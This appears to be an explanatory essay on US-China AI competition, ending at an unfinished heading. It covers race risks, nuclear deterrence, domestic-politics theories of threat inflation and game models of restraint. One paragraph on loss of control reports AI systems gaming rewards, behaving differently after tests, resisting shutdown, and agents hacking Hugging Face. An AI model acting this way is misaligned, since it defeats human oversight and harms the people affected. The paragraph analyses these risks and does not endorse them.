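# Domestic politics and fear in great-power competition over AI

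## What the United States and China are competing over, and what each fears

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the technology as a source of national power as well as profit. Private companies develop most of it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the largest American companies, and DeepSeek is the best known of their Chinese competitors. The gap between the two groups depends on the measure. Global Times, in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), cites Stanford University's AI Index, which gave the best American model a lead of only 2.7 percent in March 2026 in the Arena ratings, which are based on users' votes. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes that Chinese models are always months behind on benchmarks of the most advanced capabilities.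 The Chinese companies also compete on price. DeepSeek charged $3.96 for an amount of generated text that cost $20 from Anthropic's flagship model.

All these companies need specialised chips, which come from very few suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that make the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, bars it from selling them to China. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, including those that the American company Nvidia designs for AI. China relies increasingly on chips designed by Huawei and on the manufacturer SMIC, which uses older machines. *Socialist Planning Beat the Tech Blockade* (Wilson, 2026) is partisan in favour of the Chinese effort but includes useful figures from other sources. The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips at about a third in the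 first half of 2026, down from nearly all of it a few years earlier. The Financial Times reported that in early 2025 just under two in five units of one Huawei AI chip worked when they came off the production line, against an industry standard of about three in five.

The United States and China are competing for economic power and military advantage. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, which is an interested party, add a state's ability to understand what is going on around it. The two countries are also competing to control a technology that may improve itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AGI might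 quickly lead to superintelligence. AI systems would help engineers write better AI software and design better chips, the improved systems would help more, and the cycle would accelerate into an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production, which would slow the process down.

### Three fears

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries three dangers: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the systems they build.

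American officials openly say they fear being overtaken. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Donald Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In China the corresponding fear is containment. In September 2026 the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China*, reported Chinese experts' view that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse to stop it share the aim of holding China back. Sputnik drew on Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so the article is evidence that the fear circulates in China but poor evidence of how many officials hold it.

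Uncertainty about each other's AI capability could lead the United States and China into war. Analysts can count missiles and aircraft but have no comparable way to measure AI capability, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. Faster weapons would also leave leaders less time to think. If one country seemed about to pull far ahead, the other might attack its data centres while it still could. Taiwan, whose status Beijing and Washington already dispute, adds to the danger because so many advanced chips come from there. The general pattern is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. When Washington restricts chip sales to protect its lead, for example, Beijing has more reason to build a chip industry beyond Washington's reach, which American officials may then see as a threat. *The Promise and Peril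 of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) points out that hostile rhetoric can feed the same spiral because it affects how each side interprets the other's material moves.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would deliberately start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that seems harmless. They would worry more about such a war if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

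One fear is that people will lose control of the AI systems themselves. Developers train these systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but this tells them little about why a system behaves as it does. A system may find unintended ways to collect the reward, or behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could harm people without hating them, for example by using up resources they need, and it would have good reason to stop anyone from switching it off. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

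Racing makes loss of control more likely, because a safe system takes longer to build than an unsafe one. A government that fears losing may accept risks it would otherwise refuse, and the least cautious developer then sets the risk for everybody. But Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, since it could use part of a comfortable lead for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes China would not attack while America pulled ahead, and that Washington would use its lead for safety, for which they see little evidence.

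### How decisive a lead would be

The political scientist James Fearon questions whether the first country to reach AGI could dominate the others. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that a state whose nuclear weapons can survive a first attack can destroy an invader's cities without defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, yet neither country can safely invade it. To change that, AGI would have to give its owner either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

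Fearon thinks a disarming strike and a complete defence against nuclear attack are both unlikely. A disarming strike would require finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. The defender can add decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect command systems from outside networks. Even against a perfect missile shield, an enemy could smuggle a bomb in or release one from an underwater vehicle near a port. Rapid economic growth would not help either, because greater wealth does not make a nuclear state easier to conquer. Fearon concludes that fear of a rival developing advanced AI first does not justify panic, or costly and dangerous policies.

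He allows some exceptions. States might take new risks while repairing their deterrents, and AGI could help an attacker in a fight over territory less vital to a nuclear power than its homeland. One of his examples is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. His larger worry is terrorists with biological or chemical weapons. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own ends. His argument therefore weakens the case for fearing a rival's lead but does not address the fear of losing control of AI.

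Rendall and colleagues object that something is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. Fearon in effect answers that if we can credit a machine with whatever power we like, racing to build it makes no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. He seems to have the stronger argument on military hardware, since it rests on problems that intelligence alone does not solve. But Rendall and colleagues also argue that leaders who wrongly fear a disarming strike may still be quick to shoot in a crisis, and this holds even if Fearon is right. The danger therefore depends a good deal on what leaders believe about a lead in AI, and domestic politics helps form those beliefs.

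### Gains, parties and threats

Suppose Washington and Beijing are considering a deal that would let more American chips into China. The figures below are invented and represent each country's overall strength in AI.

| | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the deal | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After the deal | 110 | 105 | 5 |
| Change | +10 | +25 | −15 |

Both countries do well in absolute terms, but the United States does badly in relative gains, which measure how much a state gains compared with its rival. Most governments presumably care about both kinds of gain. Let *a* be a state's own gain, *b* its rival's gain, and *k* the weight, between 0 and 1, that it puts on the rival's gain. The deal is then worth *a* − *kb* to that state. For the United States, this is 10 − 25*k*, which is positive only when *k* is below 0.4.

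Zero-sum competition is the extreme case, *k* = 1, in which each side counts any gain of the other as its own equal loss. The deal is then worth −15 to Washington and +15 to Beijing. No other deal could please both, because the two values always add up to zero. An American official would be thinking this way if they counted a Chinese cancer drug developed with AI as a loss for the United States. Loss of control does not fit the scheme, because a Chinese AI system that escaped human control would endanger Americans as well.

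Relative gains matter in AI policy. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she examined implied "the larger, the better". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a lead "as large as possible" so that democracies have room to slow down.

Ideological polarisation is the distance between the policies that parties want. This would exist over AI if Democrats demanded licences for advanced models and Republicans wanted no federal rules. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust between supporters of different parties, which can be strong even when the parties agree on policy towards China. A voter who rejects a chip-export rule only because the other party's president signed it is showing affective polarisation.

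Rosenberg distinguishes threat inflation, which is knowingly exaggerating a foreign threat to persuade, from threat emphasis, which is stressing a threat the speaker sincerely believes to be great. An executive who tells senators that Chinese models have caught up is emphasising the threat if the claim is sincere, but inflating it if the executive thinks they are far behind. An observer who does not know the executive's intentions will struggle to tell which it is. Either kind of speaker might use a race argument, the claim that a country must adopt or reject a policy because a rival state would otherwise win in AI. The Trump administration has opposed AI regulation on this ground.

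A survival appeal is the stronger claim that the nation, its system of government or humanity will not survive unless the government adopts a policy. Aschenbrenner made a survival appeal for racing when he warned that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. AI experts made one for caution in a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

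Securitisation means presenting an issue as a security emergency so that ordinary debate and rules no longer apply. Max (2025) explains in *High vs. Low AGI* that it works only if the audience accepts the claim. His example is the American effort to portray European reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, a claim that European firms with good experience of the equipment may well resist.

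Such claims meet less resistance where legislatures, courts, expert bodies and the media are too weak to check a leader's claims and decisions. A legislature with no technical staff, for instance, cannot test a president's assertion that China is six months from superintelligence.

A hawk is a leader or party known for favouring force and pressure, such as a senator who would ban all chip sales to China. A dove favours restraint and negotiation, perhaps including a joint safety programme. Any agreement between rivals raises the problem of verification, or how each side can check that the other is complying, for example by inspecting data centres. A state can also try to reassure its rival with a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to imitate, which might include shutting down its most advanced training run.

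### Late 2026

By the start of December 2026 the two presidents were on warm terms, but the dispute over technology was getting worse. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November for the third time that year (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In September they had agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Yet just before the Shenzhen summit the United States had restricted Chinese access to overseas data centres, and the summit did not extend the trade truce that expires in January (Miller, *The chip war's next battleground*). Beijing threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Washington had also ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile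 truce* (2026) expected the détente to be tested by the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington, where Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections. Whether China is racing towards superintelligence at all remains in dispute. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress.

### The kinds of evidence

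Nobody has observed a complete race to superintelligence, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They can use game models to work out what rivals would do under stated assumptions, including whether two states that both prefer restraint could still end up racing, but the models can't establish that real governments fit those assumptions. In survey experiments, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. This isolates the effect of the messages, but usually on ordinary citizens reading a short text rather than on a cabinet in a crisis. Opinion polls record what people think at one moment but provide much less evidence about why.

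Historical cases involve real leaders with real stakes, but they are few and differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to be sure which difference mattered. Speeches and official documents show what politicians thought worth saying, which may not be what they believed. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues in 2025 that people were calling DeepSeek's new model AI's "Sputnik moment". His remark is good evidence of how senators talk about China, but it doesn't show how far Chinese AI had advanced.

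Pomeroy finds in *The Damocles Delusion* that a sense of their own state's power makes people rely more on gut feeling and so see greater threats. The evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and the language American foreign policy elites used during the Cold War. It concerns foreign policy in general rather than AI specifically. If the finding also applies to AI, a larger American lead might leave Washington no less afraid of China.

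## Theories of how domestic politics hardens a rivalry

Political scientists have several theories about why a government might treat a rival more harshly than the country's safety requires. They developed these theories to explain empires, wars and arms treaties, so applying them to AI takes some inference.

### Narrow interests and security myths

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder asked why industrial powers such as Germany and Japan kept expanding even after their expansion had united stronger enemies against them. He starts from the idea that some groups profit from expansion or military spending while the whole population pays. A shipbuilder gains a great deal from a larger navy, whereas each taxpayer loses too little to organise against it. Groups that are too weak to get their way alone can agree to back each other's programmes. In Germany before 1914, heavy industry and the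 navy got a fleet, and landowners got grain tariffs. The fleet antagonised Britain and the tariffs antagonised Russia, leaving Germany with more enemies than any of these groups had wanted.

Suppose a country has nine equally large groups, and three of them each want a programme worth 5 to themselves. Each programme costs 9, split equally, so every group pays 1 per programme. If the three trade support and all three programmes go ahead, each of them gains 5 − 3 = 2, each of the other six loses 3, and the country as a whole loses 12. The bargain therefore works only if the three hold most of the power or can persuade the other six that the programmes protect them.

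Snyder argues that they do this with security myths, such as the claim that one small defeat will set off a chain of larger ones. Such myths would lose credibility if disinterested experts examined them in public. Leaders who repeat the myths for long enough may come to believe them, or voters may hold the leaders to what they said.

If Snyder is right, overexpansion should be worst where a few such groups share power, and milder where a broad electorate can refuse to pay. Support for a hard policy should also come from those who profit from it. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a think tank sceptical of American military commitments, applies similar reasoning to the United States today. It argues that American power spreads the costs of an ambitious foreign policy so widely that few groups form to oppose it, while the beneficiaries promote themselves by exaggerating threats. In AI, however,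 businesses have opposing interests. Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, while an American AI developer may profit from stopping those sales, and both can lobby.

### Why exaggerated claims survive public debate

Open debate in a mature democracy, which scholars call the marketplace of ideas, should expose most security myths. Voters who would bear the burdens of a war have good reason to question the case for it, and the press, experts and opposition parties can help them. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) tries to explain why that marketplace failed before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

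Kaufmann identifies threat inflation from the claims themselves, which helps observers who cannot know what a speaker really believes. The claims may go beyond anything disinterested experts find plausible, or assume the worst on several unrelated questions at once. Officials may accept weak evidence for a threat while rejecting strong evidence against it. They may also argue in a circle, as when the Bush administration treated Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had weapons and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

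Most experts and politicians had agreed that the United States could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours without overthrowing Hussein. The administration did not try very hard to change their minds. It began instead by shifting the debate to whether Hussein might attack Americans directly, and on this question many people who had supported containment came to favour war. Kaufmann draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that when voters weigh several options by more than one standard, no system of majority voting can reliably identify what the majority wants. A politician who controls which question people argue about can therefore often control the answer. A president could similarly turn a debate about chip exports from one about trade into one about military survival.

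The White House also controlled the evidence. In October 2002 it released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons but kept 40 caveats and dissents secret until the following July. Its authority on national security gave the administration's claims more weight than those of outside critics, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had left the public frightened. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and none of them questioned the administration's claims about Hussein's intentions or his supposed nuclear programme. In two weeks of television news shortly before the war, only 4 percent of the 393 sources quoted were Americans who expressed scepticism. Support for invading without allies or United Nations approval rose from 20 percent in June 2002 to 55 percent in March 2003.

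*Militarized Patriotism* (2007) disputes this explanation, arguing that neither the president's powers nor public fear can account for the failure. It attributes the failure mainly to a form of patriotism that made opposition to the war hard to sustain. Kaufmann warns that a single case cannot show whether Iraq was typical. Cavanaugh (2007), in *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, adds the cases of early American estimates of the Soviet threat and the escalation in Vietnam. But threat inflation occurred in these cases too, so they cannot show how often debate prevents it. To learn that, researchers would also need to study cases in which a government tried to inflate a threat and failed, as Kaufmann recommends.

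If Kaufmann is right, exaggerated claims should last longest where only the government holds the evidence. Many Chinese AI developers publish their models, so American researchers can test them and contradict an official who overstates what the models can do. The researchers have much less chance of checking a claim about a secret Chinese military project.

### Outbidding

Opposition parties may fail to challenge a threat claim because they fear looking weak. In the case of Iraq, Kaufmann found that prominent Democrats preferred to attack Bush for not being tough enough. The premise is that politicians usually suffer more politically for underestimating a threat than for overestimating it. When one party calls the other soft on a rival, the accused party toughens its position, and the accuser must then go further to preserve the contrast. This can continue even if neither party believes the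 rival has become more dangerous.

In *Countering Partisanship and Threat Inflation in U.S.-China Policy*, Myrick, Eng and Weinberg describe this happening over China. They report an October 2020 survey of 1,000 American adults, taken just before the presidential election. Half imagined that Joe Biden had won and half that Donald Trump had, and both groups read that the winner would be "soft on China" despite his tough talk. The researchers then asked how the United States should treat China. The table shows the percentage who wanted China treated as unfriendly or as an enemy.

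| | Told Biden would be soft | Told Trump would be soft |
|---|---:|---:|
| Republicans | 58 | 50 |
| Democrats | 29 | 40 |

People in both parties were more hostile to China when the supposedly soft president was from the other party. However, every group in the survey read about softness, so some respondents may simply have been defending their own candidate's supposed policy. Each group also had only roughly 200 supporters of each party, so chance alone could produce the eight-point gap among Republicans. The survey measured attitudes, so it does not show that softness loses votes.

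If outbidding matters, politicians should become more hostile as elections approach, especially when an opponent has accused them of weakness. Leaders with hawkish reputations should also find it easier than doves to make peace, as Richard Nixon did when he went to China. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) examines this difference in the approval of arms control agreements.

Outbidding has limits. In a 2023 poll that Rosenberg cites, 78 percent of Americans wanted their leaders to focus on avoiding a military conflict with China, while 22 percent wanted them to focus on preparing for one. Parties may therefore compete hardest over measures whose costs voters are slow to notice, such as export controls.

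### How threat politics gets out of hand

Rosenberg writes that by stressing a foreign threat, leaders may unite the public, pass measures against the threat, win votes, distract from failures at home, or signal resolve to allies and enemies. They can also win support for policies that have little to do with the threat. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Eisenhower administration passed a large education bill by calling it the National Defense Education Act. Republican congressman Ted Yoho, who had entered politics partly to abolish foreign aid, backed a new development finance agency in 2018 because it would compete with China.

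Leaders cannot control how others use their warnings about a rival. In 1947 President Harry Truman wanted money to help Greece and Turkey resist communism, and a senior senator reportedly advised him to "scare the hell out of the American people". Truman described communism as a global danger and got the money. Republicans then asked why he was doing so little for the Kuomintang, the Chinese nationalists fighting a civil war against the communists. Truman thought aid to them would be "pouring money down a rat hole". He approved it anyway in 1948 to protect his plans for rebuilding Europe, and State Department planners recommended the least aid that would satisfy the American public. When the Kuomintang lost in 1949, Truman's opponents blamed him for losing China. Memories of that attack influenced Lyndon Johnson's decision to stay in Vietnam in the 1960s.

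Rosenberg argues that this can happen even when a leader sincerely believes the threat is great. An opponent can use a true warning as easily as a false one to demand more action, and a leader who later tries to calm the public looks weak or inconsistent. The budgets of agencies set up to deal with the threat also depend on people continuing to take it seriously. A president who had made a survival appeal about Chinese AI could face the same problem when asking Congress to accept a joint safety programme.

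Politicians do not always gain by exaggerating a foreign threat. In 2012 Barack Obama mocked his opponent Mitt Romney for calling Russia America's greatest geopolitical threat. But Rosenberg points out that Romney suffered largely because he seemed to be underestimating terrorism, so the episode is consistent with the idea that voters punish complacency.

### Negotiating abroad and at home

A leader who wants an agreement with a rival must also get it accepted at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this a two-level game. The domestic players can be legislators or any other group whose cooperation the agreement requires. In Japan in 1930, for example, the military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. The argument can therefore apply to Beijing as well as Washington.

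A country's win-set, in Putnam's term, is the set of agreements its domestic players would accept if the only alternative were no agreement. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose China offers inspections of its data centres in return for American chips, and the only open question is how many chips it gets each year. Beijing would accept 40,000 or more, and a majority of American senators would accept up to 60,000, so any number from 40,000 to 60,000 would work. If approval needs two-thirds of the senators, and that many would accept only up to 45,000, the upper limit falls to 45,000. This helps the American negotiators, who can truthfully say that a larger number would not pass. But if hawks push the limit down to 35,000, no deal is possible.

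Small win-sets also make promises less believable. A government may break an agreement because it wants to cheat or because it cannot get the agreement approved at home. Putnam calls the second case involuntary defection. Verification helps address cheating, but it cannot show Beijing whether the US Senate will approve an agreement.

Polarisation shrinks the American win-set because a treaty needs 67 of the 100 Senate votes. A president whose party holds 53 seats must win over at least 14 opponents, some of whom may reject a treaty because of who signed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) reports research by the political scientist Kenneth Schultz showing that Senate approval of treaties had become nearly impossible by the Obama years. In 2012 nearly all the Republican senators voted against a disability treaty modelled on American law, even though Bob Dole, a former Republican leader badly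 wounded in the Second World War, came to the Senate in his wheelchair to support it. The Niskanen Center, summarising Schultz's work, adds that sharp changes of policy when a new party takes office make American commitments harder to offer.

Presidents can avoid the Senate by making executive agreements, but their successors can easily withdraw from these agreements. Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, gives the example of Obama's nuclear deal with Iran. During the negotiations, Republican senator Tom Cotton wrote to Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse any deal, and Trump did withdraw from the one Obama made. Opposition in Congress should have helped Obama demand better terms, but opponents who would reject an agreement on any terms give the other side little reason to make concessions.

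Disagreement at home can also help negotiators by giving them more choice of deals. Suppose 45 percent of voters would accept only deal A, 45 percent only deal B, and 10 percent either. Each deal then has 55 percent support and could pass by a simple majority, though not under a two-thirds rule. If 90 percent would accept only A and 10 percent either, only A could pass. Putnam's real example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where the American, German and Japanese leaders each promised a policy that a minority in their own government already wanted. Foreign pressure helped those minorities win, and the governments carried out almost everything they had promised.

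If Putnam is right, agreements should fail more often when approval requires a large majority and the parties are far apart. But Myrick finds that investing in technological competition still has considerable bipartisan support in Congress. Polarisation therefore seems a poor explanation for American investment in AI, and a better one for why Beijing might doubt that a safety agreement would survive the next election.

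### Nationalism and weak institutions

In *Electing to Fight* (2005), Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder examine countries where ordinary people have begun to take part in politics before courts, parties and legislatures can manage their demands. They argue that old elites can no longer ignore the public but want to keep their privileges, while new politicians need mass support but have few established parties to organise it. Both may turn to nationalism, which lets them appeal to people with conflicting economic interests without settling those conflicts. Their rivals then claim to be better patriots, and weak courts and newspapers do little to test anyone's claims about foreign enemies. A leader may end up in a confrontation because backing down would break up their coalition.

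This should make countries stuck partway to democracy more likely to fight than stable democracies or stable autocracies, though the statistical evidence is disputed. Neither of the main AI rivals fits this description, since the United States has long-established democratic institutions, even if polarisation has weakened some of them, and China is not democratising. At most, the theory suggests that either government would rely more on nationalism if its other sources of support weakened.

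### The structural realist alternative

Structural realists think great powers would compete whatever their domestic politics. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), begins with the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. Every great power can do the others some harm, and none can be certain what the others intend. If states want survival above all and pursue it rationally, each has reason to gain as much power as it can. They may come into conflict even if they all want only to be safe.

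In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that a state expecting to decline may act while it is still strong, because even a peaceful rival could have aggressive leaders later. In his work on trade, he adds that a state has more reason for conflict if it expects to lose access to goods it needs. Both arguments fit the dispute over AI quite well, because Washington fears being overtaken and Beijing fears losing access to chips.

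A simple calculation can express the reasoning without reference to parties, lobbies or newspapers. Let *p* be the chance that a rival turns hostile, *L* the loss if it does so while one's own country is unprepared, and *c* what the country gives up to compete. Competing is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *c*. If *L* is 100 and *c* is 2, even a 3 percent chance of hostility makes competing worthwhile.

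Recent American policy gives this account some support. Biden kept many of Trump's tariffs and continued much of his China policy, even though Democrats and Republicans disagree about most things. Structural realists can also explain why voters punish softness, since a powerful rival may really be dangerous and voters may recognize the danger.

The calculation leaves out the security dilemma, in which competing may itself make the rival more hostile and raise *p*. It also takes *p*, *L* and *c* as given, although domestic politics can affect all three. Security myths can make *p* or *L* seem larger than the evidence justifies. Groups that trade support bear only part of *c*, and outbidding personally penalizes any politician who chooses restraint. Iraq is hard for a purely structural account to explain, because it was far weaker than the United States and Mearsheimer publicly opposed the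 invasion. Both accounts may be partly right, so it is useful to ask how much of the rivalry would remain without the domestic pressures.

### What evidence would separate the two accounts

Either a real threat or outbidding could produce bipartisan toughness on China, so that toughness does not show which explanation is right. Private records would be more useful. They could show that officials thought a threat was small but adopted a tough policy to protect themselves politically, as when Truman approved aid to the Kuomintang, which would mean domestic politics contributed to the policy. Sincere fear in private papers is weaker evidence for the structural account, because leaders may have come to believe their own side's myths.

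Researchers could also study the timing of policy changes. If American policy hardens before elections without any change in Chinese capability, outbidding is the more likely cause. If it hardens after Chinese chips or models improve, regardless of the election calendar, the structural account is more plausible. But the United States holds national elections every two years and AI developers release new models every few weeks, so some policy changes will fall before an election or after a model release by coincidence.

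Comparing countries that face the same rival under different political systems would also help test these theories. Structural realists expect similarly exposed countries to respond in similar ways, while the domestic theories imply that responses should vary with each country's parties, interest groups and institutions. But no other democracy competes with China in AI on the same scale as the United States, so any difference might reflect how much each country has at stake.

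A large, lasting and well-documented fall in Chinese capability would be the clearest test of whether structural realism or domestic politics better explains US politicians' demands for measures against China. If US government analysts accepted that China had fallen far behind and politicians kept demanding the same measures, domestic politics would be the better explanation. A friendly gesture from Beijing, even one that required sacrifice, would be a weaker test because structural realists could dismiss it by saying that intentions can change.

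## Game models of racing and restraint

A game model describes a situation in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. The modeller lists the choices, gives every outcome a value, called a payoff, and works out what each side would do to get the highest payoff it can. These models show how two governments that would both prefer to slow down might still race, and how domestic pressure could push them into it.

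### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing towards AGI and holding back. Each country gets *R* if both hold back, *T* if it races alone, *P* if both race, and *S* if it alone holds back.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country's best outcome is to race while the other holds back (*T*), followed by both holding back (*R*), both racing (*P*), and holding back while the other races (*S*). Suppose these are worth 5, 3, 1 and 0. If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. A sincere promise from Beijing to hold back would not help, because Washington would still do better by racing if it believed the promise.

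An assurance game differs only in that *R* is greater than *T*, so each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. Joint restraint is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. But joint racing is also an equilibrium, because neither country wants to be the only one holding back. The outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. Some writers call this game a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

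In a prisoner's dilemma, governments that want restraint have to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing cheating. In an assurance game, they mainly have to convince each other that they will hold back. A government that mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma will dismiss talks that could have worked. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may hold back while its rival pulls ahead.

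### How much trust restraint requires

Even in an assurance game, a government needs some confidence in its rival before it holds back. Let *p* be the chance, in the government's own estimate, that the rival will hold back. Restraint is then worth *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S*, and racing is worth *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. Restraint is at least as good when *p*(*R* − *T*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*). Solving for *p* gives the trust the government needs:

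*p\** = (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*))

Here *P* − *S* is what a country loses by holding back when its rival races, and *R* − *T* is what it gains by holding back when its rival does the same. The table applies the formula to invented payoffs.

| | *R* | *T* | *P* | *S* | Trust needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 3 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 0.83 |
| Survival appeal | 3 | 2 | 1 | −14 | 0.94 |
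| Domestic penalty of 0.5 for restraint | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | −4.5 | 0.92 |
| Domestic penalty of 1 for restraint | 2 | 2 | 1 | −5 | 1.00 |
| Shared danger if both race | 3 | 2 | −3 | −4 | 0.50 |
| Verification | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |

At the starting point, a government should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a five-in-six chance that its rival will too. This threshold is high, even though both countries like joint restraint best, because a country that holds back alone loses 5, while joint restraint is only 1 better than racing alone.

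A survival appeal lowers *S*. If a president convinces the public that falling behind would end American democracy, and the government acts on that belief, *S* might fall to −14. The chance of China racing that the government can tolerate would then drop from 17 percent to 6 percent.

Outbidding between parties affects the leader's payoffs more than the country's. If a leader loses votes by holding back, whatever the rival does, *R* and *S* fall by the same amount. With a penalty of 0.5, the leader needs trust of 0.92, nearly as much as after the survival appeal. With a penalty of 1, even a leader who was certain that the rival would hold back would gain nothing by doing the same. Any larger penalty puts the leader in a prisoner's dilemma, although the country is still in an assurance game. Such small penalties matter so much because *R* and *T* are only 1 apart.

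If Chinese leaders know that an American president would lose votes for showing restraint, they have reason to doubt that Washington will hold back. The electoral penalty can therefore reduce Beijing's trust in Washington, as well as raise how much Washington must trust Beijing before it holds back.

A danger that threatens both countries has the opposite effect. If a joint race would probably end with humans losing control of AI, *P* might fall to −3, and trust of 0.50 would be enough. This assumes the danger arises only when both countries race. If one country racing is enough to cause it, *T*, *P* and *S* all fall by 4. The trust needed is still 0.50, but now because racing alone has become so unattractive.

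Verification raises *S*, because a country that discovers early that its rival is racing can resume racing before it falls far behind. It may also make the rival less likely to race in secret, which would raise *p*. Jervis (1978) reached similar conclusions in general terms in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*. He found cooperation more likely when exploitation does the victim little harm and brings the exploiter little gain, when both sides benefit greatly from cooperating and suffer greatly from mutual hostility, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

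### Gaining trust by taking a risk

The formula takes a government's trust as given. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd asks how two rivals could come to trust each other more. He defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use a version of Kydd's model in which each state is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. A benign state gets 2 from joint cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative rival. A hostile state gets 1 from joint cooperation and 2 from exploitation. Either type gets 0 if neither state cooperates and −1 if it cooperates alone. By the formula above, a benign state playing once needs trust of at least 0.5 to cooperate.

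The two states play twice, and the first round is worth α times as much as the second. Cooperating in the first round is a costly signal if benign states will risk it and hostile ones won't. Suppose the trust each side starts with, *t*, is below 0.5. A hostile state that pretends to be benign gives up α in the first round, whoever it is facing. In return, it has a probability *t* of facing a benign state, which it can exploit for a gain of 2 in the second round. Pretending is therefore not worthwhile if α is at least 2*t*.

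A benign state that cooperates in the first round gains α if the other is benign and loses α if it is hostile, for an average loss of α(1 − 2*t*). It will take this risk for a chance *t* of a friendship worth 2 in the second round if α is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). With *t* at 0.25, the signal works if the first round is worth between 0.5 and 1 times the second. With *t* at 0.1, the range is only 0.2 to 0.25.

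Kydd concludes that benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. That is true in this example, but when trust is low, a government would have to judge the stakes very precisely. In AI, sharing some safety research might risk too little to prove anything, while halting all advanced training might be too risky to try. Yoder and Haynes found that people in a laboratory experiment cooperated less often than the model predicts, especially when they began with little trust.

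*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies signalling to a later stage, when a state is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. The state wants to convince its rival that it would not use the advantage to override the rival's sovereignty, because the rival might otherwise attack first.

### Which game an AGI race would be

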